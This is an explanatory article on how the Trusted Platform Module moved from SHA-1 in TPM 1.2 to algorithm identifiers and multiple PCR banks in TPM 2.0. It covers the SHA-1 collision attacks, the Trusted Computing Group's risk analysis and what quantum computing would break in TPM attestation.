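# From SHA-1 in TPM 1.2 to algorithm agility in TPM 2.0, and what it teaches about post-quantum roots of trust

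## What a Trusted Platform Module does with hashes and signatures

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small cryptographic processor, present in most PCs and servers, that records the software a computer ran while starting up and signs that record so that others can check it. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the specifications, and chip companies make the parts. TPM 1.2, the version of the 2000s, relied throughout on one hash function, SHA-1, in which cryptanalysts found weaknesses in 2005. Its successor, TPM 2.0, lets the TCG add and retire algorithms. In March 2026 the TCG added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, including the signature scheme ML-DSA, as it announced in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

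TPMs exist because software cannot effectively verify itself. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) gives the example of antivirus programs, which malware running with the same privileges can switch off. The record of what ran therefore has to be kept where ordinary software cannot rewrite it. The TCG wanted PC makers to put a TPM in every machine, so the part could add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. The result was a passive chip that only responds to commands. According to *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0* (Arthur and Challener), the designers moved every function they could from the chip into software and left resistance to physical attack to the manufacturers. Some TPMs today run as protected firmware on the main processor instead of on a separate chip.

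The Trusted Computing Group counts the TPM among a computer's roots of trust, which its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines as the components that users must trust because nobody can detect their misbehaviour.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length, 20 bytes for SHA-1 and 32 for SHA-256. Changing one bit of a firmware image produces a completely different digest. There are far more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest. The function's security depends on nobody being able to find such inputs.

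An attacker can try to defeat a hash function in three ways. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two different inputs with the same hash and can choose both. In a second-preimage attack, which is harder, one input is fixed and the attacker must find a different input with the same hash. In a preimage attack, the attacker has only a hash and must find an input that produces it. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, lists the strength of each approved function against all three attacks in bits, where *n* bits means roughly 2^*n* hash computations.

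| Hash | Collision | Preimage | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | under 80 | 160 | 160 − L |
| SHA-256 | 128 | 256 | 256 − L |
| SHA-384 | 192 | 384 | 384 |

L is the base-2 logarithm of the message's length in 512-bit blocks. A firmware image of 64 mebibytes has 2^20 blocks, so L is 20, and finding a second preimage under SHA-1 would still take about 2^140 computations. Finding a collision takes less work because any two inputs with the same hash will do. Among 2^80 random inputs to a 160-bit hash, there are so many pairs that one probably matches, and cryptanalysts have found ways to produce SHA-1 collisions with less work than that.

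The gap matters for a TPM. An attacker who wants a malicious bootloader to pass for one that a vendor has already published needs a second preimage, because the vendor's file will not change. But a collision is enough if the attacker supplies code to the vendor and can prepare two files in advance, a harmless one to submit for approval and a malicious one with the same hash to install later.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed the message and that it has not changed since. In practice the signer hashes the message and signs the digest, so if two messages have the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key. For example, a chip maker can sign a statement that a particular public key belongs to a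 genuine TPM from its factory, and anyone who already has the maker's public key can check it.

### Following one boot

When a PC powers on, its processor first runs a small piece of firmware that should be write-protected. Before handing over control, this firmware hashes the next component and sends the digest, called a measurement, to the TPM. The next component does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system's kernel. This process, called measured boot, does not prevent any component from running. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts it with secure boot, in which each stage checks the signature on the next and halts the machine if the check fails. Under measured boot, a malicious bootloader will run, but the TPM receives its hash first.

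The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each the size of one digest. A PC's TPM has 24 of them, according to Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*. Software has no command for writing a value into a PCR. It can only extend one:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Take a register that starts at zero, and let the firmware measure a bootloader (m1), which then measures a kernel (m2):

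- after the bootloader, PCR = H(0 || m1)
- after the kernel, PCR = H(H(0 || m1) || m2)

If the same two measurements had arrived in the opposite order, the register would hold H(H(0 || m2) || m1), a different result because the outer hash gets a different input.

A toy hash with small numbers shows how the register's final value depends on the order of the measurements. Let H(p || m) be the remainder when 7p + 3m + 5 is divided by 101, with m1 = 12 and m2 = 40. If m1 comes first, the register goes from 0 to 41 and then to 8. If m2 comes first, it goes from 0 to 24 and then to 7.

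The toy also has a flaw that a real hash must not have: an attacker can work out which measurement will produce a chosen register value. Say a malicious bootloader with measurement 99 runs, which takes the register from 0 to 100. To return the register to 8, its value after a clean boot, the attacker needs an m for which 700 + 3m + 5 leaves a remainder of 8. Solving for m gives 37, so the malware extends the register with 37, and the register no longer shows the infection. No such shortcut is known for SHA-256. The attacker would have to try about 2^256 candidate values, which is why nobody can force a PCR to a value of their choosing.

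Osborn and Challener explain that a PCR represents a unique sequence of measurements because the hash is "assumed to be a one-to-one function". No hash is strictly one-to-one, so the uniqueness holds only as long as nobody can find collisions. If two bootloaders have the same digest, they produce the same PCR value.

Extending and resetting are the only ways to change a PCR. A restart clears the registers, and certain PCRs have their own reset command. Hashing does not protect against resets. Lacko and Švenda recount that attackers with physical access have forced a separate TPM chip to reset while the computer kept running, and then fed it the measurements of a clean boot.

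### The event log and the quote

A final PCR value reveals little by itself because it is a single digest representing perhaps dozens of measurements. The computer therefore keeps an event log, which lists every measurement and describes what was measured. The log is stored in ordinary memory because the TPM has little room, so malware can edit it. Anyone reading the log can detect such edits by repeating the extend operations from the start and comparing the results with the values in the TPM.

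A remote verifier, such as a company server deciding whether to let a laptop onto the network, wants to know what the machine booted. It sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM hashes the selected PCRs and signs the result together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote. The nonce prevents an infected machine from sending a quote that it saved before the infection. In TPM 2.0, the quote carries only a digest of the registers, and software has to fetch the values separately, because the TPM may hold several PCR banks, one set of registers for each hash algorithm, and the full list could overflow the response buffer.

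Lacko and Švenda list what the verifier should then check:

1. The signature on the quote is good and leads back to a manufacturer the verifier trusts.
2. The measurements in the log match known components.
3. Replaying the log produces the PCR values in the quote.

All of this can succeed and still miss a component that nobody measured, because it appears in neither the log nor the PCRs. Lacko and Švenda looked for such gaps by running Linux systems in virtual machines and capturing every command that reached an emulated TPM. The systems used versions 245 to 258 of systemd, the software that manages startup on many Linux distributions. They found undocumented changes in behaviour and measurements too inconsistent for reliable attestation on the affected systems, and the hash function caused neither problem.

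### The keys, and secrets tied to a boot

The first check on that list depends on two keys. The endorsement key (EK) gives a TPM its identity, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for this key to show that the TPM is genuine. The attestation key (AK), which TPM 1.2 called an identity key, signs the quotes.

An EK is unique to its chip, so if it signed every quote, anyone collecting quotes could follow one machine from service to service. The TCG therefore restricts the EK and encourages owners to create separate signing keys for separate purposes. An EK is typically a decryption key and signs nothing. The verifier must therefore establish that a given AK is in the same chip as a certified EK, a step that *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring PC firmware, also describes. The usual method is a challenge in which a certificate authority encrypts a secret with the public EK and ties it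 to the AK. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both keys. A TPM therefore needs public-key encryption as well as signatures, and a replacement for RSA has to cover both.

The TPM also restricts what an AK can sign, so that malware cannot write a false quote and have the chip sign it. Every statement the TPM produces about its own state begins with a fixed marker. When software submits outside data for signing, the TPM checks the first bytes and does not sign the data with an AK if they match the marker.

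Sealing also uses the PCRs, but without a verifier. Software gives the TPM a secret and a set of PCR values, and the TPM releases the secret only when the PCRs hold those values. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client applications, describes this as binding data to an expected measured state. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption works this way, so a disk stays locked if malware has altered the bootloader. A legitimate firmware update or a change of hash function also alters the measurements, and can lock the owner out unless somebody seals the secret again or has kept a recovery key.

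### Three places where an algorithm can be fixed

Anyone who wants to replace SHA-1 or RSA in this arrangement has to find every place that depends on the old algorithm. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the problem as spanning protocols, applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure. For a TPM, the places to check are the data formats in the specification, the chip, and the software around the chip, and different people control each of them.

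The TCG sets the data formats. A PCR in TPM 1.2 is 20 bytes long to match a SHA-1 digest, so a 32-byte SHA-256 digest does not fit. A chip maker cannot fix this alone, because every program that uses the chip is written for 20-byte values.

The manufacturer chooses a TPM's hardware, which typically includes a processor, working memory, flash memory and read-only memory (ROM), and may include dedicated circuits for hashing and public-key arithmetic. The manufacturer can replace code in flash if the design allows it, but nobody can replace the circuits or ROM after the chip leaves the factory. A new algorithm that needs more working memory than the chip has will not run, even if the specification supports it.

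The surrounding software belongs to firmware vendors, operating system developers, and the companies that run verifiers. D'Onghia and Lioy give an example from Linux, whose kernel can keep measuring files after boot. It has supported SHA-512 for these measurements since version 3.13 and SHA-3-512 since version 6.7, but an administrator still has to turn the option on, and the TPM needs a PCR bank for the same hash. A verifier whose list of approved components holds only SHA-1 digests cannot check SHA-256 values, even if they come from a new TPM.

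### What a large quantum computer would break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that TPMs have relied on. Estimates of how large it must be keep changing. *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), from Alice & Bob, a company that develops quantum computers, estimates the requirements for a machine that nobody has built. Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, reports its figures as 22,593 cat qubits (a type of qubit with built-in protection against one kind of error) and three days of running time.

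Quantum attacks weaken hashes much less. Grover's algorithm speeds up brute-force preimage search and in effect halves the strength in bits, so SHA-256 would drop from 256 to 128. For collisions, D'Onghia and Lioy report that the best known quantum attack does not significantly improve on the classical one. They still recommend SHA-384 or longer for measured boot, which looks more like a comfortable margin than a necessity because 2^128 steps remains out of reach.

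For a TPM, the damage would therefore be to the keys. An attacker could compute the private half of an AK from its public half and sign a quote with any PCR values. With the manufacturer's certificate key, the attacker could certify TPMs that do not exist. The registers would still record every boot correctly, but no verifier could trust the signature on their values. SHA-1's weakness, by contrast, made the signed digests doubtful while the signatures remained secure.

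D'Onghia and Lioy also warn that attackers can collect signatures now and attack them once quantum computers can break them. This seems a minor worry for quotes, because the nonce ties each quote to a single exchange, so an attacker gains nothing by forging an old one. The greater risk is a TPM that can use only RSA or elliptic curves and is still in service when a large enough quantum computer exists.

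## 2000 to 2009: SHA-1 built into TPM 1.2, and the attack of 2005

In early 2000 the engineers who later formed the Trusted Computing Group had to choose a hash function, realistically either MD5 or SHA-1. More products used MD5, but they chose SHA-1. Arthur and Challener, who both worked on the TPM specifications, recall that it was the strongest commercial hash at the time and would still fit in a small, cheap package. The choice looked lucky in 2004, when a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions for MD5, a year after the release of the first widely deployed TPM, version 1.1b.

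The designers also chose the rest of the chip's cryptography to keep the price down. RSA was the only public-key algorithm it had to support. They required no symmetric cipher (fast encryption that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt), because leaving it out made the chip cheaper and avoided trouble with export rules on products that could encrypt data in bulk. The TPM therefore had to encrypt its own data structures directly with RSA, which limited them to 256 bytes, so a short digest was an advantage.

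The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2003), the volume of the TPM 1.2 specification that defines its data formats, requires every chip to support RSA, SHA-1, HMAC and MGF1. HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to produce a checksum that only holders of the key can compute, and MGF1 uses a hash function to stretch a short input into a long string of bytes. In TPM 1.2 both use SHA-1, so the chip depended on only two algorithms, RSA and SHA-1. The same list assigns numbers to some optional ciphers, including AES in three key sizes, but SHA-1 is the only hash function on it.

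### Where the specification fixes SHA-1

A digest in TPM 1.2 is a plain array of 20 bytes, without a field to say which function produced it. Other formats use this array or copy its length, which is how SHA-1 spread through the design:

| Part of the design | What the specification fixes |
|---|---|
| PCR values, and digests over several PCRs | 20 bytes, computed with SHA-1 |
| Secrets that authorise the use of a key | 20 bytes |
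| Nonces | 20 bytes |
| Authorisation of commands | HMAC with SHA-1, keyed with such a secret |
| Encryption of stored keys | RSA with a padding method built on SHA-1 and MGF1 |
| Signatures by identity keys, including quotes | RSA over a SHA-1 digest |

SHA-1 also appears in the names of four of the chip's commands listed in the contents of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2003), including TPM_SHA1Start and TPM_SHA1CompleteExtend.

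All of this was deliberate. A comment beside the definition of the digest reads, "It is understood that algorithm agility is lost". The reason it gives has more to do with authorisation than with boot measurements. To use a protected key, software has to prove that it knows the key's 20-byte secret by computing an HMAC over the command. The TPM, which stores the secret in encrypted form alongside the key, computes the same HMAC and compares the two. A longer digest would have changed the secret, the checksum and the encrypted structure that holds the key. According to the comment, changing the size would therefore require a new version of the specification.

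Signature and encryption schemes were slightly more flexible. Each had a 16-bit identifier, and manufacturers could add their own schemes if these were at least as strong as the listed ones. But they could not replace SHA-1 in the PCRs this way, because the digest had no identifier to change.

### When TPM 1.2 was written

The Trusted Computing Group was already writing the TPM 1.2 specification in 2003, before the 2005 attack on SHA-1. Revision 62 is dated 2 October 2003, and the change history in the group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) begins in June of that year. Arthur and Challener date the development of TPM 1.2 to 2005–2009, which would mean the group built the chip around SHA-1 after cryptographers had attacked it. A legal notice in the surviving files carries a 2005 copyright, so the group probably reissued them. The comment about lost agility therefore very likely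 predates the attack by more than a year.

The later dates fit the revisions and the spread of the chips better. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2005) dates revision 85 to 13 February 2005, the same month the attack on SHA-1 became public. By then it was hard to find a commercial PC without a TPM of some version. ISO/IEC (2009) published TPM 1.2 as an international standard in May 2009, four years after the attack, with the same digest format. The Trusted Computing Group issued another revision, *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), in February 2011.

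Changing the hash would have been awkward even in 2003, because TPM 1.2 kept every programming interface of version 1.1b so that older software would still run.

### The attacks of 2005, 2017 and 2020

SHA-1 reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running state of 160 bits. Each block changes the state in 80 steps, and the state after the last block is the digest. An attacker looking for a collision takes two blocks that differ in a few chosen bits and tries to control how that difference moves through the steps. The attacker can cancel a change introduced at one step with further changes over the next five, and combines many of these corrections. Each correction works only with some probability, and the attack requires so much computation because the combined probability over all the steps is low.

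Before 2005, cryptanalysts had simplified their analysis by treating SHA-1's additions and logical functions as if they were all XOR. In the first 20 steps, this approximation ruled out many of the patterns of differences that would have needed the least computation. Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu dropped it for the first 10 to 15 steps and found a more complicated way to get from any starting difference to the pattern they wanted. They could then use two pairs of blocks in a row. The first pair leaves a small difference in the state, and the second produces the opposite difference, which cancels it. They estimated that the attack would take about 2^69 hash computations. Brute force would take 2^80, about 2,000 times as many.

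Even at 2^69 operations, the attack was impractical in 2005. Arthur and Challener give 2^63, probably confusing it with later work. A timeline in Leurent and Peyrin's slides for *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020) lists 2^69 for February 2005, followed by several unpublished attacks with complexities between 2^51 and 2^63.

It took twelve years for anyone to produce an actual collision. CWI and Google (2017), a Dutch research institute and the internet company, announced it on 23 February 2017. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, describe what they did:

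SHA-1(P || M1 || M2 || S) = SHA-1(P || M1′ || M2′ || S)

P is the beginning that both files share, M1 and M2 are the two colliding blocks in one file, and M1′ and M2′ are their counterparts in the other. Once the states agree again, the attacker can add any ending S to both files and their hashes will still match. This is an identical-prefix collision. The colliding blocks look random and the attacker has little control over their contents, which makes them hard to use. Stevens and colleagues made two PDF files that contain the same image data but show different pictures, because the differing bytes change how a viewer reads that data.

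A chosen-prefix collision is more useful to an attacker because the two files can begin with completely different content. Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first one for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They started with two unrelated prefixes and searched by brute force for short additions that brought the difference between the two hash states into a manageable set. They then removed the remaining difference with nine further pairs of blocks. Using this method, they created two PGP keys (PGP is a system for signing and encrypting email) with different names but the same SHA-1 digest. Anyone who certified the key in the attacker's name would unknowingly certify the key in the victim's name too.

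| Year | Collision | SHA-1 computations | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Identical-prefix | 2^69 | Theory only |
| 2017 | Identical-prefix | 2^63.1 | 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years |
| 2020 | Identical-prefix | 2^61.2 | About $11,000 (estimate) |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix | 2^63.4 | 900 GPUs for two months, $75,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because Leurent and Peyrin measured theirs on a particular graphics card, on which the 2017 attack would come to 2^64.7. They also estimated that the job, which cost them $75,000, could be repeated for $45,000, because they had paid high rental prices and lost time on tuning.

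All of these are collision attacks, and none of them produces a second preimage.

### The Trusted Computing Group's own analysis

After 2005, the Trusted Computing Group reviewed its specification to see which uses of SHA-1 the new attack could harm. Its summary, *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2*, describes two protections. The TPM generally adds a random value to the data before hashing, either fresh or unknown to outsiders. It also hashes data in fixed structures, which leave an attacker little to manipulate.

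A random value helps because an attacker has to calculate colliding blocks for one particular state of the hash function. Suppose an attacker has spent months on two blocks that collide after a known beginning P. If the TPM puts 20 fresh random bytes in front of them, the hash function is in a different state when it reaches the blocks, and they almost certainly no longer collide. The attacker would have to start again after seeing the random value and finish before the exchange was over. A secret value has much the same effect, since the attacker cannot work out the state in advance. The random value has to come before the attacker's data, because if it comes afterwards it is part of the shared ending S and the blocks still collide.

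The extend operation shows how a fixed structure helps against collision attacks. It hashes the old PCR value and the new measurement, 20 bytes each, and SHA-1 processes those 40 bytes as a single padded block. The published collisions need at least two full blocks, or 128 bytes, of random-looking data, which cannot fit in the 40-byte input.

The Trusted Computing Group found one exception, which it called a corner case. When the command that makes RSA signatures hashes the caller's data itself, the value it adds to the data comes from outside the TPM. The group said it had chosen this value "inadvertently" and that a fresh random value would have solved the problem.

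The description matches a structure in the 2003 specification called TPM_SIGN_INFO. It consists of a 2-byte tag, 4 bytes naming the command, a 20-byte nonce that the caller provides, a 4-byte length and then the data. An attack on it would run like this:

1. The attacker picks a nonce. All 30 bytes before the data are now known.
2. The attacker adds 34 bytes of data to complete the first 64-byte block, and computes two pairs of colliding blocks to follow it.
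3. The attacker finishes two documents, one harmless and one not, with the same length and the same digest.
4. The key's owner agrees to sign the harmless one, using the attacker's nonce. The signature is also valid for the other.

Nobody could have completed the second step in 2005, but by 2020 it would have cost about $11,000. Even then, the flaw would not help anyone forge a quote, because the specification allows this signature format only for ordinary signing keys, not identity keys.

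The group's conclusion therefore seems sound for the chip itself. However, it covers "the TPM and its responses", and SHA-1 also matters before any data reaches the TPM, because firmware usually hashes each boot component and sends only the digest. The component may be several megabytes of code, with plenty of room for two odd-looking blocks, and the hash starts from SHA-1's standard initial state without a random value. If two versions of a component collide, the TPM receives the same digest for both and cannot distinguish them.

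### Who could use a collision against a TPM?

Within a week of the 2017 announcement, Metzger asked on the cryptography mailing list whether a break of SHA-1 could affect TPM 2.0, which still accepted SHA-1 alongside SHA-256. Those who replied in the thread, *TPM and SHA-1*, immediately discussed what an attacker would have to control.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thought Metzger was asking the wrong question. He wrote that the collision just announced did not affect any version of the TPM, and that most people use the chip only to store keys, as with BitLocker, "for which SHA-1 problems are irrelevant". He acknowledged that a more standard collision attack was a harder case, but doubted that anyone used attestation for something worth attacking, or that an attack on it was feasible.

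He was probably right that attestation was rare. Darren Moffat replied that people from HP and Intel had given talks on using it in OpenStack, software for running clouds, to decide which servers should receive a virtual machine. Jeremy Stanley pointed out that OpenStack's administrator guide described the feature in some detail. Moffat did not know whether anyone used it in production.

Gutmann's argument holds for an attacker who arrives after the software has shipped, because that attacker would need a second preimage of the existing boot code to get a sealed disk key out of a TPM. If software stores a key without tying it to PCR values, boot measurements do not matter. BitLocker supports the argument less well, because when its disk key is sealed to PCRs, two bootloaders with the same digest would both unlock the disk.

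James Hughes considered a different attacker and wrote that an attack would be hard "but trivial with collusion". The attacker prepares two versions of a piece of code with the same SHA-1 digest and gets the harmless one into a PC's firmware. It passes review and ships, and its digest goes on the lists of approved digests. Later the attacker installs the other version on a target machine. The event log and the PCRs are the same as before, and the TPM signs a genuine quote.

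This attacker must influence the firmware before its release and later write the second version to the target. The second step may be harder. If the machine accepts only signed updates and the signature covers a SHA-256 digest, a SHA-1 collision will not get the malicious version past that check.

Ben Laurie, a software engineer, raised another difficulty. The collisions then available produced two files that differed in only a few blocks, so the harmless version would also have to contain the malicious code, along with an instruction that switched it on depending on a few bits. A careful reviewer might ask what this was for. Laurie called the attack "somewhat hard to pull off, but not impossible". He also wondered whether attestation might avoid the problem by using an HMAC with a random key. Hughes answered that, as far as he understood, the measurement was a straight SHA-1 hash of the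 firmware.

Laurie's objection held for about three years. With a chosen-prefix collision, the two images can contain different programs from the first byte, so the harmless one need not include any malicious code. The only suspicious thing a reviewer could find in it is some 600 bytes of random-looking data, and firmware images contain a lot of such data, including compressed code and keys.

A firm that wanted to betray its customers would not need a collision. It could ship bad firmware and publish its digest as the approved one, and no hash function would stop it. A collision is worth the money mainly when outsiders inspect the firmware, or when the attacker is one employee or supplier whose work the firm reviews. Some attackers have gone to that sort of trouble. Stevens and colleagues recount that the makers of Flame, espionage malware discovered in 2012, used a then-secret chosen-prefix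 collision attack on MD5 to forge a signature and pass the malware off as a Windows update.

The same case suggests that Hughes overstated his claim that no amount of review would catch a prepared collision. Researchers identified the attack behind Flame from the forged file alone, without the harmless file it collided with, because these attacks leave recognisable patterns of differences in the blocks. A reviewer could run the same kind of test on a firmware image before approving it, although reading the source code would not reveal a collision.

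## 2005 to 2014: Algorithm identifiers replace fixed algorithms in TPM 2.0

The Trusted Computing Group began work on a successor to TPM 1.2 soon after the 2005 attack on SHA-1, although its own analysis had found the chip almost unaffected. Arthur and Challener explain the decision with the cryptographic axiom that algorithms only get weaker over time. The working group's original mandate covered only "digest agility", the ability to use hash functions other than SHA-1. By the time the group published the first version of TPM 2.0 in March 2013, it had also redesigned the key formats, the authorisation rules and the way a TPM encrypts data, mostly because a longer digest would not fit into the old structures.

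### Why SHA-256 did not fit

A TPM can create far more keys than it has room to store. TPM 1.2 therefore encrypts each new key with a parent key and gives the result to software to store on disk. To use the key, software sends the encrypted structure back and the TPM decrypts it. The parent is a 2,048-bit RSA key, so it can encrypt at most 256 bytes in one operation. RSA decryption is slow on a cheap chip, so the designers wanted loading a key to require only one decryption.

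The TPM saves space by storing only half of an RSA private key. The key comes from two secret primes, P and Q, each 128 bytes long. Their product is part of the public key and needs no encryption, so the TPM encrypts only P and divides the product by P to recover Q when it loads the key.

The Trusted Computing Group's 2005 revision of the TPM 1.2 data formats gives the size of every field in the encrypted structure. The last column here shows what the same fields would need with SHA-256:

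| Field | Bytes with SHA-1 | Bytes with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of contents | 1 | 1 |
| Secret that authorises use of the key | 20 | 32 |
| Secret that authorises moving it to another TPM | 20 | 32 |
| Digest of the key's public data | 20 | 32 |
| Length of the prime | 4 | 4 |
| The prime P | 128 | 128 |
| Total | 193 | 229 |

Not all of the 256 bytes are available, because RSA is secure only if the sender mixes random padding into the data before encrypting it. TPM 1.2 uses a padding method called OAEP, which takes up two digests and two more bytes. For an RSA key of *k* bytes and a digest of *h* bytes, the room left for data is *k* − 2*h* − 2:

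- with SHA-1, 256 − 40 − 2 = 214 bytes, enough for the 193-byte structure
- with SHA-256, 256 − 64 − 2 = 190 bytes, too few for the 229-byte structure

A 2013 draft standard from the industry consortium OASIS, for software that uses cryptographic hardware, sets the same SHA-1 limit for TPM data, minus five bytes for a header. Replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 would both enlarge the structure by 36 bytes and reduce the available room by 24. With SHA-384, the structure would need 277 bytes, more than the entire RSA block.

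In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), David Challener recalls how tight the original design was. He and David Grawrock, who chaired the working group, counted bits at a blackboard one evening and ended with about three to spare. The table shows 21 spare bytes for an ordinary key, so he may have been remembering a different structure or the largest permitted version of this one. The 2005 document gives the maximum size as 214 bytes, which is exactly the limit, but its field sizes add up to only 212.

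The group could have patched TPM 1.2 instead by lengthening only the digest of the public data and keeping the 20-byte secrets and the SHA-1 padding. The structure would have grown to 205 bytes and still fitted, but the chip would have gone on depending on SHA-1 for padding and authorisation. The patch would also have worked only once, because the same change for SHA-384 would have made the structure 221 bytes, too large to fit.

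Arthur and Challener describe two other ways out that the group rejected. Splitting the structure into blocks would have meant several slow RSA operations for every key. Larger RSA keys would have cost more, slowed the chip and required sizes that few products used at the time. A short calculation shows how much larger they would have had to be. If parent and child are both RSA keys of *k* bytes, each prime takes *k*/2 bytes, and the structure fits only if

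1 + 3*h* + 4 + *k*/2 ≤ *k* − 2*h* − 2, which means *k* ≥ 10*h* + 14

Each move to a longer hash would have forced a move to a longer RSA key. SHA-1 needs a key of at least 214 bytes, and RSA-2048 has 256. SHA-256 needs 334 bytes, or 2,672 bits, which in practice means RSA-3072. SHA-384 needs 494 bytes, which means RSA-4096. The time for a private-key operation grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so RSA-4096 would have been about eight times as slow as RSA-2048.

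### Encrypting keys with a symmetric cipher

The group instead followed most other systems in encrypting data with a symmetric cipher and using public-key encryption only to protect the cipher's key. Symmetric ciphers are fast and have no practical limit on data size. Governments had loosened export rules since the first TPM, so shipping a chip with a built-in cipher was no longer a problem.

In TPM 2.0, a parent key's private part includes a secret random value, from which the TPM derives a cipher key, usually for AES, and an HMAC key. The TPM encrypts a child key with the cipher and computes an HMAC over the result to detect tampering when software sends the key back. Once the parent is in the chip, loading the child takes no public-key operation. The TPM needs the parent's RSA or elliptic-curve key only when importing a key from outside.

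As a useful side effect of this change, a parent key's algorithm no longer limits its child's, so a small elliptic-curve key can protect a large RSA key. In TPM 1.2, the parent itself had to encrypt the child, but the usual elliptic-curve methods do not encrypt data directly. Symmetric encryption removed that obstacle, so TPM 2.0 could replace RSA as well as SHA-1.

According to Arthur and Challener, the group under Grawrock first settled the main features, then decided to make all the structures independent of particular algorithms. Microsoft later supplied a full-time editor, David Wooten. The group wanted a specification that a computer could compile, so Wooten wrote an emulator alongside the text, and much of the specification is C source code. A manufacturer who starts from this code can choose which algorithms to include.

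### A number for every algorithm

TPM 1.2 had already assigned numbers to algorithms, such as 1 for RSA, 4 for SHA-1 and 5 for HMAC. A key's description included one of these numbers, and the designers expected to add other public-key algorithms without changing the general format. But a digest did not include the number of the hash algorithm that produced it.

In TPM 2.0 an algorithm identifier is a 16-bit number, and it appears wherever the choice of algorithm can vary. RSA, SHA-1 and HMAC kept their old numbers. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) lists the identifiers together with the standard that defines each algorithm. Some of its entries, in the hexadecimal notation it uses, are:

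| Algorithm | Identifier | Purpose | Label in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0x0001 | Public-key algorithm | TCG Standard |
| SHA-1 | 0x0004 | Hash | TCG Standard |
| AES | 0x0006 | Symmetric cipher | TCG Standard |
| SHA-256 | 0x000B | Hash | TCG Standard |
| SM3 | 0x0012 | Hash, a Chinese standard | Assigned |
| RSASSA | 0x0014 | RSA signature | TCG Standard |
| ECDSA | 0x0018 | Elliptic-curve signature | TCG Standard |
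| ECC | 0x0023 | Elliptic-curve keys | TCG Standard |
| SHA3-256 | 0x0027 | Hash | Assigned |

The registry also records which algorithms depend on others. For example, a chip that offers RSASSA signatures must implement RSA. Elliptic curves are numbered separately from algorithms, so 0x0003 means the curve NIST P-256 in a command's curve field and the old cipher Triple DES in an algorithm field. The number 0x0010 means "no algorithm", and software uses it to leave a field blank.

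The Trusted Computing Group does no cryptanalysis of its own and adds algorithms to the registry when its members need them, so an entry is not a recommendation. This helps to explain why the registry includes Chinese ciphers, as well as the Brainpool curves that German authorities favour. The label "Assigned" means only that an algorithm has a number. "TCG Standard" means that at least one of the group's specifications requires the algorithm, and "TCG Legacy" marks algorithms the group wants to phase out.

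Arthur and Challener expected this arrangement to make weak algorithms easy to drop, since the group could remove one from the approved list without rewriting the specification. In August 2023, eighteen years after the attack that started the redesign, the registry still listed SHA-1 as a TCG Standard, and no algorithm in it had the Legacy label. Removing an algorithm has proved much slower than adding one, probably because old software and records still depend on it.

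### Tagged digests and PCR banks

In TPM 2.0, software that extends a register sends the hash's identifier first and then the digest:

- SHA-1: 00 04, then 20 bytes, for 22 in all
- SHA-256: 00 0B, then 32 bytes, for 34 in all

The TPM uses the identifier to work out how many bytes to read. Some other digests start with a length instead, because the key or command they belong to already determines the algorithm. The *Tpm20.h File Reference* for iPXE, an open-source boot program, lists the first form as the structure TPMT_HA and the second as TPM2B_DIGEST.

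Tagged digests made it possible to keep several PCR banks in one chip, one for each hash function. A bank of 24 registers takes 480 bytes of memory for SHA-1, 768 for SHA-256 and 1,152 for SHA-384. A chip with active banks for SHA-1 and SHA-256 handles a boot measurement like this:

1. The firmware hashes the bootloader twice, once with each function.
2. It sends one extend command with the number of the register and both tagged digests.
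3. The TPM extends that register in the SHA-1 bank with the SHA-1 digest, and in the SHA-256 bank with the SHA-256 digest.

Old software can keep reading the SHA-1 bank while new software reads the other one. The event log must also hold both digests so that a verifier can replay it for both banks. Firmware can also send small pieces of data unhashed, and the TPM then computes the digests for all its banks.

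If the firmware supplies only a SHA-1 digest, the TPM leaves the SHA-256 bank unchanged. If that bank is active but the firmware never extends it, its registers keep their starting values, and malware that runs later can extend them with the measurements of a clean boot. A verifier who trusts the SHA-256 bank because of its stronger hash would then be worse off than one who reads the SHA-1 bank.

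Software must specify a bank when it reads registers or requests a quote. Selecting registers 0 and 7 in the SHA-256 bank takes six bytes: 00 0B 03 81 00 00. The first two are the identifier for SHA-256, and 03 means three bytes of selection bits follow, one bit for each of the 24 registers. The byte 81 is 10000001 in binary, which selects registers 0 and 7. Replacing 00 0B with 00 04 selects the same registers in the SHA-1 bank.

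The TPM computes the digest in a quote with the attestation key's (AK's) hash algorithm, which can differ from the bank's. An AK set to SHA-256 can therefore sign a quote over SHA-1 bank values that a prepared SHA-1 collision could have produced, so a verifier has to check the algorithm identifiers of both the AK and the bank.

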